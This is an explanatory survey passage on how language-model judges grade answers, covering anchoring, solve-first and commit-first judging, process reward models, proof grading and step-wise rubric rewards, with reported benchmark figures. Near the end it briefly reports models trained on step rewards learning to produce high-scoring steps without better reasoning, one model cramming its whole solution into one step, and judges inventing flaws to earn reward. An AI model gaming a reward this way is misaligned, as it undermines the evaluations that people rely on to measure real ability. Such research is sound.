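Psychologists call a similar effect in people anchoring, where a number someone has just seen pulls their own estimate toward it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests for the effect in judges that can see an earlier score. It also tests two remedies, step-by-step reasoning and an explicit warning, on one combination of model and task, and neither reduced the effect.

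Researchers call the general approach reference-guided judging. The reference answer can come from the judge itself, as in the MT-Bench test, or from a person or a stronger model.

### The Depth-CoT recipe

Depth-CoT is the solve-first style of Mix-GRM, the judge that also learned Breadth-CoT. Zhang and colleagues built its training examples with DeepSeek-V3:

1. The model judges a pair of answers with an ordinary prompt, and a language model splits the rationale into units, as for Breadth-CoT.
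2. The model solves the task itself and writes out its reasoning.
3. From the list of principles, it picks the most critical, preferably one and at most three.
4. It discards the old judgments and writes a new one for each chosen principle, treating its own solution as the ground truth. The solution goes into the first judgment, and the rationale ends with a verdict.

If z is the written solution and pk is a principle, the new judgment is

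jk = refine(pk | z)

so each judgment depends on the solution as well as on the principle.

Solving the problem first helped on the chemistry question that misled the Breadth-CoT judge. The Depth-CoT judge worked out that the most likely reaction was between zinc and silver nitrate. It then marked down the longer answer for picking a different reaction and chose the correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues call this step-by-step verification, but the judge works through its own steps rather than checking the answer's. On the triangle question from RewardBench 2, a solve-first judge can reject any answer other than "acute and scalene" without finding the false claim that 80° is greater than 90°. Because it doesn't check the argument, it may also accept an answer that reaches "acute and scalene" through nonsensical reasoning. Finding the faulty sentence requires step checking, a different form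 of verification.

The recipe also has two weak points. First, the solutions in the training examples came from the task alone, but the finished judge writes its solution with both answers in view, as GPT-4 did when it copied mistakes. Second, nothing forces the verdict to follow from the solution, so the judge could solve the problem correctly and still choose the wrong answer for its detail.

A judge that has a correct solution must still decide how much credit a partly correct answer deserves. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares judges with expert graders on real students' mathematics. The strongest models, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3 Pro, differed from the expert's score by at least two points on 26.3% and 28.7% of the solutions, respectively. No judge matched the expert's score exactly more than 38% of the time. Large disagreements were most often about how severe an error was. The judges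 often gave partial credit for work that followed from a miscalculation, while the experts kept strictly to the rubric.

### Why the order matters

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as a judge of answers to grade-school mathematics problems. When the prompt told the judge to solve the problem itself, verify the candidate answer, and reject it when uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Another prompt made the judge write down its own answer before any comparison and accept the candidate only if the two matched. This reduced the share to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the candidate answer the whole time.

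| What the judge did | Wrong answers accepted | Questions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Scored the answer in front of it | 90.6% | 1,319 |
| Followed an instruction to solve and verify | 71.9% | 128 |
| Wrote down its own answer, then compared | 1.2% | 128 |
| Solved the problem without seeing the candidate | About 1% | 1,319 |

The judge that solved the problems without seeing the candidate answers accepted 97% of the correct ones, so its low false-positive rate did not come from rejecting everything.

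The wrong answers in this test were unusually convincing, so 71.9% isn't a typical error rate, but the judge still accepted 65% of a more ordinary set of wrong answers. The 1.2% is imprecise because only about 90 of the 128 answers were wrong, so it represents a single mistake. The larger test in the last row makes the low rate more believable, as does a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters that accepted only 3.5% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first.

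More capable judges and larger panels reduced the problem much less. A 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family accepted 77% of the convincing wrong answers. A panel of three judges from different families accepted 55%, even though all three had to approve. Judges that score how correct an answer looks tend to accept the same wrong answers, so adding more of them helps little.

Zhou concludes that the decisive factor is whether the judge commits to its own answer. That seems right, but the two prompts differ in more than the order of the work. The ordinary scoring format puts the score before the explanation, so the verifying judge may have given its score before writing any working. The judge that committed first also had no discretion over the verdict, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the judge's own. These differences could explain some of the improvement.

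Common evaluation software has not adopted the method. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined the default judge prompts of eight widely used frameworks. None of the 24 prompts for which committing to an answer makes sense requires it. Nine tell the judge to work out the problem when it can already see the candidate answer. Gozel traced all nine to a single prompt through a typo that people had copied along with it.

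#### A limit on false positives

Zhou also proves a simple limit on how often a judge that commits first can accept a wrong answer. Let c be the correct answer to a question, a the candidate's answer and s the judge's own. The judge accepts only if s = a. Suppose the candidate is wrong, so a ≠ c. If the judge accepts, then s = a, which means that s ≠ c and the judge is wrong too. Accepting a wrong answer therefore requires the judge to make a mistake of its own, and

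P(accept | candidate wrong) = P(s = a | candidate wrong) ≤ P(s ≠ c | candidate wrong) = 1 − solving accuracy

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so as a judge it should accept at most 7% of wrong candidates. Out of 1,000 wrong candidates, it would get about 70 of the questions wrong itself, and it would accept a candidate only where both had made the same mistake. At the measured acceptance rate of 1.2%, it would accept about 12, so roughly one in six of its mistakes matched the candidate's.

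The limit assumes that the judge finds its answer independently of the candidate. Without independence, the accuracy measured when the judge works alone says little about its accuracy with a wrong answer in view. This gives a test for anchoring. The judge that followed the instruction to solve and verify accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, ten times the limit, so it can't have been solving the problems independently and accepting only matches. Zhou turns the excess, Δ, into a minimum amount of information that must have passed from the candidate to the judge's supposed solution:

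information ≥ 2Δ² = 2 × (0.719 − 0.07)² ≈ 0.84 nats, or about 1.2 bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The calculation assumes that the judge solved the problem and made the comparison as instructed.

The solving accuracy in the formula refers only to questions that the candidate got wrong, which are probably harder than average. A judge might solve 93% of all questions and a candidate 80%. If the candidate also misses every question the judge misses, the judge fails on 7 of the candidate's 20 wrong answers in every 100 questions, and the limit rises to 35%. The effect was small in Zhou's larger test, where the candidate was wrong on about 80% of the questions, so the same worst case gives a limit of about 9%. It would be larger for a judge of strong models, which mostly fail on hard questions.

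The judge accepts a correct answer only when its own solution is correct, so a judge that solves 60% of the questions rejects 40% of the correct answers to them.

The same reasoning extends to a pair with one right and one wrong answer. Let q be the judge's solving accuracy and m the share of its mistakes that match the wrong candidate. When its answer matches neither candidate, it has to guess. Its accuracy on pairs is then

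q + (1 − q)(1 − m) / 2

If a judge solves 93% of the problems, one in six of its wrong answers matches the wrong candidate, and it guesses when its answer matches neither candidate, it picks the correct candidate 96% of the time. If it solves only 50% of the problems, that falls to 71%. A judge that solves 30% and shares half its mistakes with the wrong candidate is right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Solving first helps a weak judge only if its mistakes differ from the candidate's.

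### When the judge's own answer is wrong

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge that can solve a problem is also good at judging other answers to it, using 11 judge models on 21 tasks. Each judge answered the questions itself and separately marked three weaker models' answers as correct or incorrect. The marking prompt told the judge to first solve the question independently, but the judge could already see the answer it was marking.

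Judges in these tests leaned toward marking answers correct, so they did well whenever the answer happened to be correct, whether or not they could solve the question. To remove this effect, the researchers calculated a partial correlation. Let G be 1 if the judge solved the question, J be 1 if it marked the other model's answer correctly, and A be 1 if that answer was correct. With r for an ordinary correlation, the link between solving and judging is

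r(G, J | A) = [r(G, J) − r(G, A) · r(J, A)] / √[(1 − r(G, A)²)(1 − r(J, A)²)]

A value of 0 means no link, and 1 means a perfect link. Of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset in the main results, 25 had values below 0.3 and none reached 0.5, so judges often failed to apply their knowledge.

The researchers then gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference, a method they call self-reference. The correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 exceeded 0.5. The benefit was clearest on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, when the judge knew the answer and the other model didn't. Judges' F1 scores there, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.46 to 0.75 with the ordinary prompt and 0.78 to 0.97 with self-reference.

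When the judge's own answer was wrong, self-reference made its judgments worse, because the judge could penalize a correct answer for not matching its own. On MMLU-Pro, self-reference beat the ordinary prompt only for judges that answered more than about half the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets.

Some of the highest correlations came from writing and roleplay. With self-reference, they rose from 0.12–0.46 to 0.42–0.93 on writing, and from 0.07–0.41 to 0.45–0.91 on roleplay. The judges first compared two chatbots' replies and chose A, B or a tie, then used that verdict as the reference for marking another model's verdict on the same replies. Because they never wrote a story or played a role themselves, the gains are not clear evidence that solving first works for matters of taste.

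Much of the correlation on these tasks follows from arithmetic. Suppose that A and B are the only possible verdicts, and that the judge approves another model's verdict only if it matches its own. The judge then assesses the other verdict correctly when its own is right and incorrectly when its own is wrong. The correlation is therefore 1 however often the judge is right, and allowing ties lowers it only slightly. So we can't tell from these results whether writing a story helps a model judge other stories.

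#### Two programming tasks

Gozel found the same dependence on the judge's ability with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. One task was to write a program that merges overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 got high scores from a combination of the judge and some visible tests, yet failed hidden tests. A typical faulty program merged the intervals 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, which don't touch. The judge found the faulty line, described what it did, and gave it as a reason for full marks. When the judge had to write its own solution first, no faulty programs got high scores in either run.

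On another task, parsing durations written as text, the number of faulty programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75 when the judge wrote its own program first. That program accepted badly formed input, so programs with the same fault looked correct by comparison.

A simple test predicted where the method would fail. Gozel asked each judge to solve the tasks three times and ran the solutions against the hidden tests. Neither Opus nor the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the duration task. Haiku solved the interval task all three times, while Opus solved it only once. Opus, the more expensive model, was also the worse judge of that task under the ordinary prompt, since Haiku gave high scores to only 4 faulty programs out of 96. Opus's perfect result after committing to a solution may be partly luck, because that solution could easily have been faulty.

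Zhou found a similar pattern in programming. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, overestimated the share of working programs among its top choices by 59 percentage points. Committing to its own solution first raised the overestimate to 64 points. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first reduced the overestimate from 38 points to 23.

### Removing the official answer

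A judge given an official answer doesn't have to rely on its own. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) measured how much such an answer contributes compared with written criteria. Six model configurations answered open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, and the same six graded the answers. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the criteria and scoring levels, then the official answer as well.

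The main measure is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than between judges. It would be 1 if every judge gave the same scores. Lin also measured how far apart the judges placed the six writers on the five questions where the scores differed noticeably.

| What the judge had | Reliability | Median spread between writers, compared with the full rubric |
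|---|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | 68% |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference, but removing the official answer made the judges disagree more and raised the average score by 7.4% of full marks. Extra reasoning effort changed very little when the judges had the official answer, but it mattered when they didn't. Without the answer, one model's grades differed from the full-rubric consensus by 14.3% of full marks at low effort and 11.4% at high effort.

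Without the official answer, a mathematics question kept 108% of its spread and one civics question kept 102%. The judges could work out those answers themselves. Questions they could check only against the official answer kept between 30% and 36%. Solving the problem first can replace an answer key when the judge can work out the answer, but helps little otherwise.

The judges' scores for the six writers' essays differed by no more than 4% of full marks, whether the judges had a 26-level rubric or no guidance. The exam boards publish no official answers for essays, and no human graded these, so we can't tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't distinguish between them.

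This evidence is thin because the comparison of spreads rests on only five questions. Reliable judges may also be inaccurate, since they can agree on a wrong score. But *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) also found a benefit from giving judges the source document. The worst judge with the document had a balanced accuracy of 0.775, compared with 0.587 for the best judge without it and 0.5 for guessing.

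### Questions with many good answers

Having the judge commit to an answer first works well in arithmetic because any two correct answers are the same number. But if 50 answers to a question are equally good and the judge picks one at random, requiring a match would reject 98% of good candidates. The limit on false positives would still hold, but only because the judge accepted almost nothing. This can happen even with factual questions. If the question asks for a color of the rainbow, a judge that commits to "blue" would reject "green".

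Programs avoid some of this difficulty. Two correct programs may have almost no lines in common, but a computer can run both on the same input and compare the results. Condolence letters can't be compared this way. A judge can only measure how closely each candidate resembles its own letter, and a candidate could differ from that letter because it is better.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested references on more open-ended tasks, using 11 open models as judges and human preferences as labels. The judges' accuracy across five datasets averaged 72.3% with a plain prompt and only 73.3% when they wrote their own reference answers first. The gain came mostly from an adversarial test of instruction following, where accuracy rose from 61.7% to 66.7%. Accuracy fell from 74.6% to 73.5% on MT-Bench conversations and from 70.2% to 69.5%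 on summaries. These results fit the idea that a judge's own answer helps when the task has definite requirements to check, although the two declines are small.

Reference answers from a stronger model, GPT-4o, were more useful, at least with good instructions. They raised the average to 74.0% with a simple prompt and to 79.1% with a prompt that explained how to use them. The second prompt reached 76.7% on MT-Bench. So a good example can help with matters of taste, but the successful prompt also gave the judge principles to apply, including factual accuracy, brevity and close attention to the instruction. The reference illustrates these principles more than it defines the one right answer.

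Solving first can also make a judge focus on the wrong thing. On the Japanese question about Afghanistan and Pakistan, the Depth-CoT judge first wrote its own account of the subject. It then judged the replies on how fully they covered the context and chose the detailed English one. It did not take into account that the user had written in Japanese. A judge that keeps at most three principles, and preferably one, can easily miss a requirement that isn't part of its solution.

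Zhou suggests that a judge of open-ended work could commit in advance to a rubric instead of an answer. This would keep its standards independent of the candidates. But the judge would have to write the rubric from the question alone, and lists of criteria written that way made GPT-4o less accurate.

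## Checking a solution one step at a time

Unlike solve-first judging, step checking examines the candidate's own argument, so it can catch a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. It can also grade a proof, which has no short final answer to compare.

The judge reads the solution as a series of steps. For each step t, it estimates rt, the probability that the step is correct given the problem and the steps before it. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, show a model's attempt to find the average score of 30 students, of whom 20 scored 80, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100. Slightly shortened, it goes:

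1. The total is 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2.
2. That equals 80 × 21 + 90 × 8 + 100.
3. So the total is 1,680 + 720 + 100 = 2,500.
4. The average is 2,500 / 30 = 83.33.

Step 2 turns one of the 100s into an 80. The total should be 2,520 and the average 84. Suppose a judge gives the four steps scores of 0.98, 0.05, 0.90 and 0.95. It can turn them into a single result in several ways:

| Rule | Result | Meaning |
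|---|---|---|
| Multiply the scores | 0.04 | The probability that every step is correct |
| Take the lowest score | 0.05 | The solution is as good as its weakest step |
| Find the first score below 0.5 | Step 2 | The solution is wrong, and this is where it goes wrong |

Multiplying the step scores is the natural rule if each score is the probability that a step is correct when all the earlier ones are, but it penalizes longer solutions. A solution of 20 steps that each score 0.98 gets 0.67 if the scores are multiplied and 0.98 if the lowest score is used. In practice the choice may not matter much. When Lightman and colleagues used a step checker to pick solutions to competition problems, 78.2% of its picks had the right answer with multiplication and 77.6% with the lowest score.

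Steps 3 and 4 are harder to classify because their arithmetic is valid but they start from a wrong number. Lightman and colleagues avoided the question by labeling each solution only up to its first error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts every step that depends on an error as wrong. A judge's accuracy on individual steps therefore depends partly on which convention the labels follow.

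### Training on labels for every step

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* made the method widely known. It compared two kinds of reward model. One was trained only on whether each solution reached the correct final answer (outcome supervision). The other, called a process reward model (PRM), was trained on a label for each step (process supervision).

People labeled the steps as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of these solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the latest version of the PRM, so they contained at least one mistake that the PRM had missed.

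For the main test, a model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The PRM achieved the 78.2% reported above. The outcome-trained model did only slightly better than a majority vote, which takes the most common answer, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

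The two reward models had learned from different solutions, which makes their results harder to compare. The researchers therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large PRM instead of human labelers, and process supervision still did better. They think step labels help because they show where a solution went wrong, which a model trained on outcome labels has to infer. Earlier researchers had found little difference on grade-school problems, perhaps because they had far fewer step labels.

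These tests counted the judge's chosen solution as correct if its final answer was correct. They show that step labels help a judge find right answers, but they don't directly measure whether it can recognize sound reasoning.

### Verifiers that reason about each step

The original PRM gave each step a score without explaining it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, trained a judge that writes an analysis of the step and a short Python program to test it. The system runs the program, adds the output to the judge's text, and only then asks whether the step is correct. The score is the probability the judge gives to "Yes". With more computing power, the judge can repeat this N times and average:

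score of step t = (1/N) × [P1(Yes) + P2(Yes) + … + PN(Yes)]

The researchers avoided paying for human labels by having a model complete each partial solution many times and recording how often it reached the known answer. They labeled a step wrong if it lowered this success rate to less than 80% of its previous level. For example, a drop from 60% to 30% would count as an error, but a drop from 60% to 54% would not.

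Pandit and colleagues object that such labels measure whether a step could still lead to the right answer, not whether it is true. A model can make a false statement and recover later. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this by having a language model judge the same steps and dropping any solution on which the two methods disagreed. That removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples.

They tested the judge on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected from 12 open models. The judge must name the first wrong step or declare the solution free of errors. If a is its accuracy on solutions with an error and b its accuracy on flawless ones, its score is

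F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A judge that approves everything has a = 0, so its score is zero. GPT-4o scored 61.9%, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, averaged about 88%. With repeated sampling, a 1.5-billion-parameter GenPRM beat GPT-4o, and a 7-billion-parameter GenPRM beat a specialized PRM ten times its size.

Later work disagrees somewhat about how much step labels matter. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that rewarding a judge only for its verdict on the whole solution also improves its checking of steps, since a judge that finds the faulty step is more likely to get the verdict right. But in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the best model on ProcessBench still used additional large-scale step labels in training, and a model trained on approximate labels that are easy to produce did very badly.

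### How small error rates add up

A judge that rejects a solution when any step looks wrong has more chances to make a mistake on a longer solution. If it wrongly flags a correct step with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, it rejects a correct solution of n steps with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table assumes that f is 2%. The last column also assumes that the solution has one wrong step, which the judge notices 80% of the time.

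| Steps | Correct solutions rejected | Faulty solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 83% |
| 20 | 33% | 86% |
| 50 | 64% | 93% |

The judge rejects nearly every 50-step solution. It rejects some faulty solutions only because it wrongly flags a correct step, which makes it look better at catching errors than it is. To reject no more than 5% of correct 50-step solutions, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per step.

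In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain solutions, such as those with an unusual approach, so the true figures would be less extreme. The problem is also smaller when the judge ranks solutions of similar length, because false alarms lower all their scores. It is most serious when the judge must accept or reject a single long argument.

### Grading proofs

Pandit and colleagues built a test of proof grading from 80 recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and human experts spent more than 500 hours labeling 1,860 steps. A step counted as correct only if it was both true and properly justified. The table gives F1 scores from October 2025, calculated the same way as for ProcessBench.

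| Judge | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8% | 89.5% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 85.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.6% | 83.7% | 60.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 73.4% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5% | 64.9% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4% | 28.2% | 2.5% |

Newer models would probably do better, but the weaker judges approved nearly every step, so missed errors were a much bigger problem for them than false alarms. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the specialized PRM that GenPRM overtook, scored 78.3% on the easier problems of ProcessBench but 37.3% here.

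More reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on individual steps from 61.5% at the lowest reasoning setting to 74.6% at the highest. Taking a majority vote over many quick judgments barely helped the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

A majority vote can miss errors that a single check would sometimes find. If each check has a 30% chance of noticing a particular flaw, a majority of seven independent checks would notice it only 13% of the time, but at least one would notice it 92% of the time. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) therefore rejects a proof if any check finds a flaw. Its best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error.

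On 1,000 olympiad solutions with human grades, this raised the share of faulty proofs that GPT-5 mini caught from about 66% to 82%. The share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%. However, some apparent false alarms are correct rejections of proofs whose errors the human graders missed. A review of 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected and the graders had accepted found that GPT-5 had identified a critical error in nine and a minor error in another nine. Its objections to the other two were nonsense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much weaker model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. Human labels may no longer be accurate enough to evaluate the best judges.

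#### A judge for proofs without an answer key

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge to grade proofs without a reference solution. It lists the problems it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Unlike a PRM, it doesn't have to score each step, but it still has to find faults in the argument. If experts gave the proof a score of s and the judge gave it s′, the judge's reward is

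1 − |s′ − s|

A judge can get this reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invents the flaws it lists. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score, and multiplied the reward by the second model's rating. The average rating of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Because the second model produced those ratings, they are weaker evidence than a fresh review by experts would be.

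The judge then supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs. On the hardest problems, the final system wrote many proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best until one passed every check or the system reached the limit on rounds. Human experts confirmed that the system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the top human score was 90.

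If each of the 64 checks independently had a 2% chance of rejecting a sound proof, the proof would pass them all only 27% of the time. That is acceptable for a system that can write more proofs, but not for a judge grading a student's only proof.

### Compared with solving first

Checking each step is most useful when correct answers often come from bad reasoning, which happens more on hard problems. In ProcessBench, experts found an error in 3.5% of the grade-school solutions with a correct final answer. The share rose to 18.8% for MATH, a set of competition problems, and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

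The main disadvantage of checking step by step is that the judge has to read the candidate's argument, and a persuasive one can mislead it. A judge that solves the problem first is protected against this because it commits to its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's.

The PRM in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, for instance, approved a plausible error in a probability problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solution counted five ways for the bags to end up with their original colors, one for each color. There are ten, because Bob's bag has two balls of the color Alice moved. A judge that had worked out the probability itself would have got 1/3, not the solution's 1/6, and could have seen that the solution was wrong.

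A judge can also fail to notice that a solution leaves something out. In one of Pandit and colleagues' examples, a proof by cases omits a case, so it is incomplete even if every sentence in it is true. To notice the omission, the judge has to know what a complete proof would contain, which is close to knowing how to write one.

Checking steps may reduce the need to understand the problem, but it doesn't remove it. Pandit and colleagues had the three models that wrote the solutions check their own work. On most problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But judges that were better at solving hard problems generally ranked higher. People have a similar difficulty. The annotators for ProcessBench had doctoral-level expertise, yet hesitated when they didn't know how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. The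 researchers still discarded about 30% of the solutions being checked because too few annotators agreed.

A reference solution can bias a judge against solutions that take a different route, so Lightman and colleagues gave their labelers only the final answers. A judge could similarly solve the problem first and keep only its final answer. While checking the candidate's steps, it would treat a different answer as a sign of a possible error.

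### Rubric items tied to steps

A rubric can list the errors a step checker should look for. Sanders, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, collected wrong solutions in programming, mathematics and chemical engineering, and had a model turn the mistakes into checklists of about 250 errors per subject. The judge marks a new solution wrong if any relevant item applies. The checklists improved the judge's accuracy at classifying solutions by up to 11.6%. Reasoning models often try an idea and abandon it, so the system first shortens each solution to the steps that affect the final answer. Otherwise the judge might reject a good solution for a mistake that was corrected in a later step.

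Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, go further and attach each rubric item to a particular step. They do this because reinforcement learning usually applies one reward to a whole response, so training rewards wrong steps when the final answer is right and penalizes correct steps when it is wrong. In 1,000 solutions by a small Qwen model, a language model judged 18.2% of the steps in right-answer solutions to be wrong and 49.9% of the steps in wrong-answer solutions to be correct.

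The second figure depends on how the judge treats steps after an error. The judge was told to assume that all previous steps were correct, so it could count a valid calculation from a wrong number as a correct step. Under the stricter convention of *Hard2Verify*, the share would be lower. The judge also found no wrong step in 18 solutions with wrong final answers, which suggests that it missed some errors.

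GPT-5 wrote the rubrics by solving each of about 16,000 problems several times and comparing its correct and incorrect attempts. Each item describes a step that a good solution should contain, a mistake to avoid, or an unusually good idea. For example, one problem is to find xy + 1/(xy), given x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4. Its rubric lists multiplying the two equations as a step, and forgetting the 2 that appears when the product is expanded as a mistake.

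During training, the model writes several solutions with numbered steps. A judge, GPT-OSS-20B, decides whether each rubric item applies and to which step. The system adds up the rewards and penalties for each step, compares the total with the totals for the same step number in the other solutions, and applies the result only to the text of that step. A separate reward for a correct final answer applies to the whole solution.

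Two of the researchers checked the judge's decisions on 664 rubric items. They agreed with the judge 89.3% of the time on whether an item applied. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.76. When the researchers and the judge both named a specific step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time, so about a fifth of these rewards may go to the wrong step.

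Training worked despite this noise. The baseline is Rubrics as Rewards, an earlier method that gives the whole solution a single rubric score.

| | Rubrics as Rewards | Step-wise rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Average on six mathematics tests, 8-billion-parameter model | 69.0% | 72.5% |
| Average on six mathematics tests, 32-billion-parameter model | 73.1% | 75.8% |
| Right answer with every step correct, AIME 2025 (8 billion) | 34.5% | 46.7% |
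| Responses that loop, AIME 2025 (8 billion) | 48.1% | 26.5% |

The gains were larger on tests with longer solutions, as one would expect if the benefit comes from locating errors. The third row is imprecise because its samples are small: it compares 10 solutions out of 29 with 14 out of 30. Looping means repeatedly rewriting or rechecking the same steps. Xie and colleagues attribute looping to rubrics that reward visible effort, but the model looped in 56.8% of its responses even before training, so the rubrics can't be the only cause.

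Any reward for steps also gives the model being trained something new to exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on PRM scores can learn to produce high-scoring steps without reasoning any better. Xie and colleagues limit this by scaling the rubric rewards separately from the reward for the final answer. When they removed the comparison between attempts at the same step, training collapsed and the model began putting its whole solution into one step.

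### Steps in an essay or a conversation

Some texts outside mathematics also divide into steps. *BioPRM* (2026) describes a judge that checks laboratory protocols, where each instruction can be right or wrong and a mistake can ruin what follows. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) divides a doctor's note by medical problem, then into individual statements. In one example, the judge gave a score of 0.03 to an invented referral to a neurologist. An MRI scan missing from the note had no statement to score, so the judge needed a separate completeness score to catch it.

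Step-by-step checking is harder to apply to an essay. A judge could treat each sentence or paragraph as a step, but it would need to know what makes a step correct. It can check a factual claim, or whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. But a dull paragraph isn't an error in the same sense, and it doesn't invalidate the paragraphs after it. Multiplying the step scores would make little sense, because one weak paragraph would give an otherwise excellent essay a low score.

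In a conversation, the obvious step to check is a single reply, but its quality may depend on what happens later. A question that seems unhelpful at first may lead to a much better answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the same difficulty for AI agents, where it often isn't clear whether a single action is correct and researchers have to estimate this from the outcome. A developer could do the same for conversations by measuring how often a reply leads to a satisfied user. But those labels would be based on what people liked, so the judge would be predicting preferences one reply at a time.

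Many faults in ordinary writing also aren't in any one sentence. In the earlier example about Afghanistan and Pakistan, a step checker could approve every sentence of the English answer and still miss that the user had asked in Japanese.

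## The two methods compared in one experiment

Studies of LLM judges usually differ in several ways at once, including the base model, the training data and the style of reasoning. The Mix-GRM experiment in *Beyond Length Scaling* comes close to varying only the style of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained copies of one small model on the same tasks, taught some to judge by principles and others to solve the problem first, and tested them on the same benchmarks. They concluded that judging by principles suits preference, solving first suits correctness, and using the wrong style makes a judge worse. Their results after the first stage of training mostly fit this, but after the second stage only the claim about correctness clearly holds.

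### Four judges from one model

The experiment started with Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The training data contained about 30,900 pairs of answers. Nearly half came from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences that covers chat, science, programming and several languages. Four other datasets supplied 4,000 pairs each, on programming, mathematics, safety and instruction following. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used about 9,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning on verdicts (RLVR) used 21,000.

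The judges learned from different rationales during SFT:

- The baseline judge learned from ordinary rationales, which DeepSeek-V3 wrote in response to a standard judging prompt.
- The breadth judge learned from merged lists of principles (Breadth-CoT).
- The depth judge learned from rationales that solve the task and then compare the answers on one to three principles (Depth-CoT).
- The mixed judge, which is Mix-GRM itself, learned from Breadth-CoT on preference tasks and Depth-CoT on correctness tasks.

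All four then went through the same reinforcement learning. None of them learned to check a candidate's solution step by step, so the experiment tests only the form of verification in which the judge solves the problem first.

The styles take about the same amount of compute to run. On the test items, the breadth judge averaged 824 tokens, the mixed judge 731 and the depth judge 702, so if the depth judge does better on a task, longer output isn't the reason. The comparison with the baseline is less even. DeepSeek-V3 needed about two rounds of reasoning to produce a Breadth-CoT or Depth-CoT example but only one for an ordinary rationale, and the researchers' table of resource use omits the baseline.

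For testing, Zhang and colleagues sorted the parts of RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, RMB and PPE into seven preference subtasks and eleven correctness subtasks. They left the safety items out of this comparison. Each benchmark counts equally in the averages, regardless of how many items it has.

### Accuracy on preference and correctness

| Judge | Preference after SFT | Correctness after SFT | Preference after RLVR | Correctness after RLVR |
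|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68.2% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Breadth | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Depth | 65.9% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Mixed | 70.0% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

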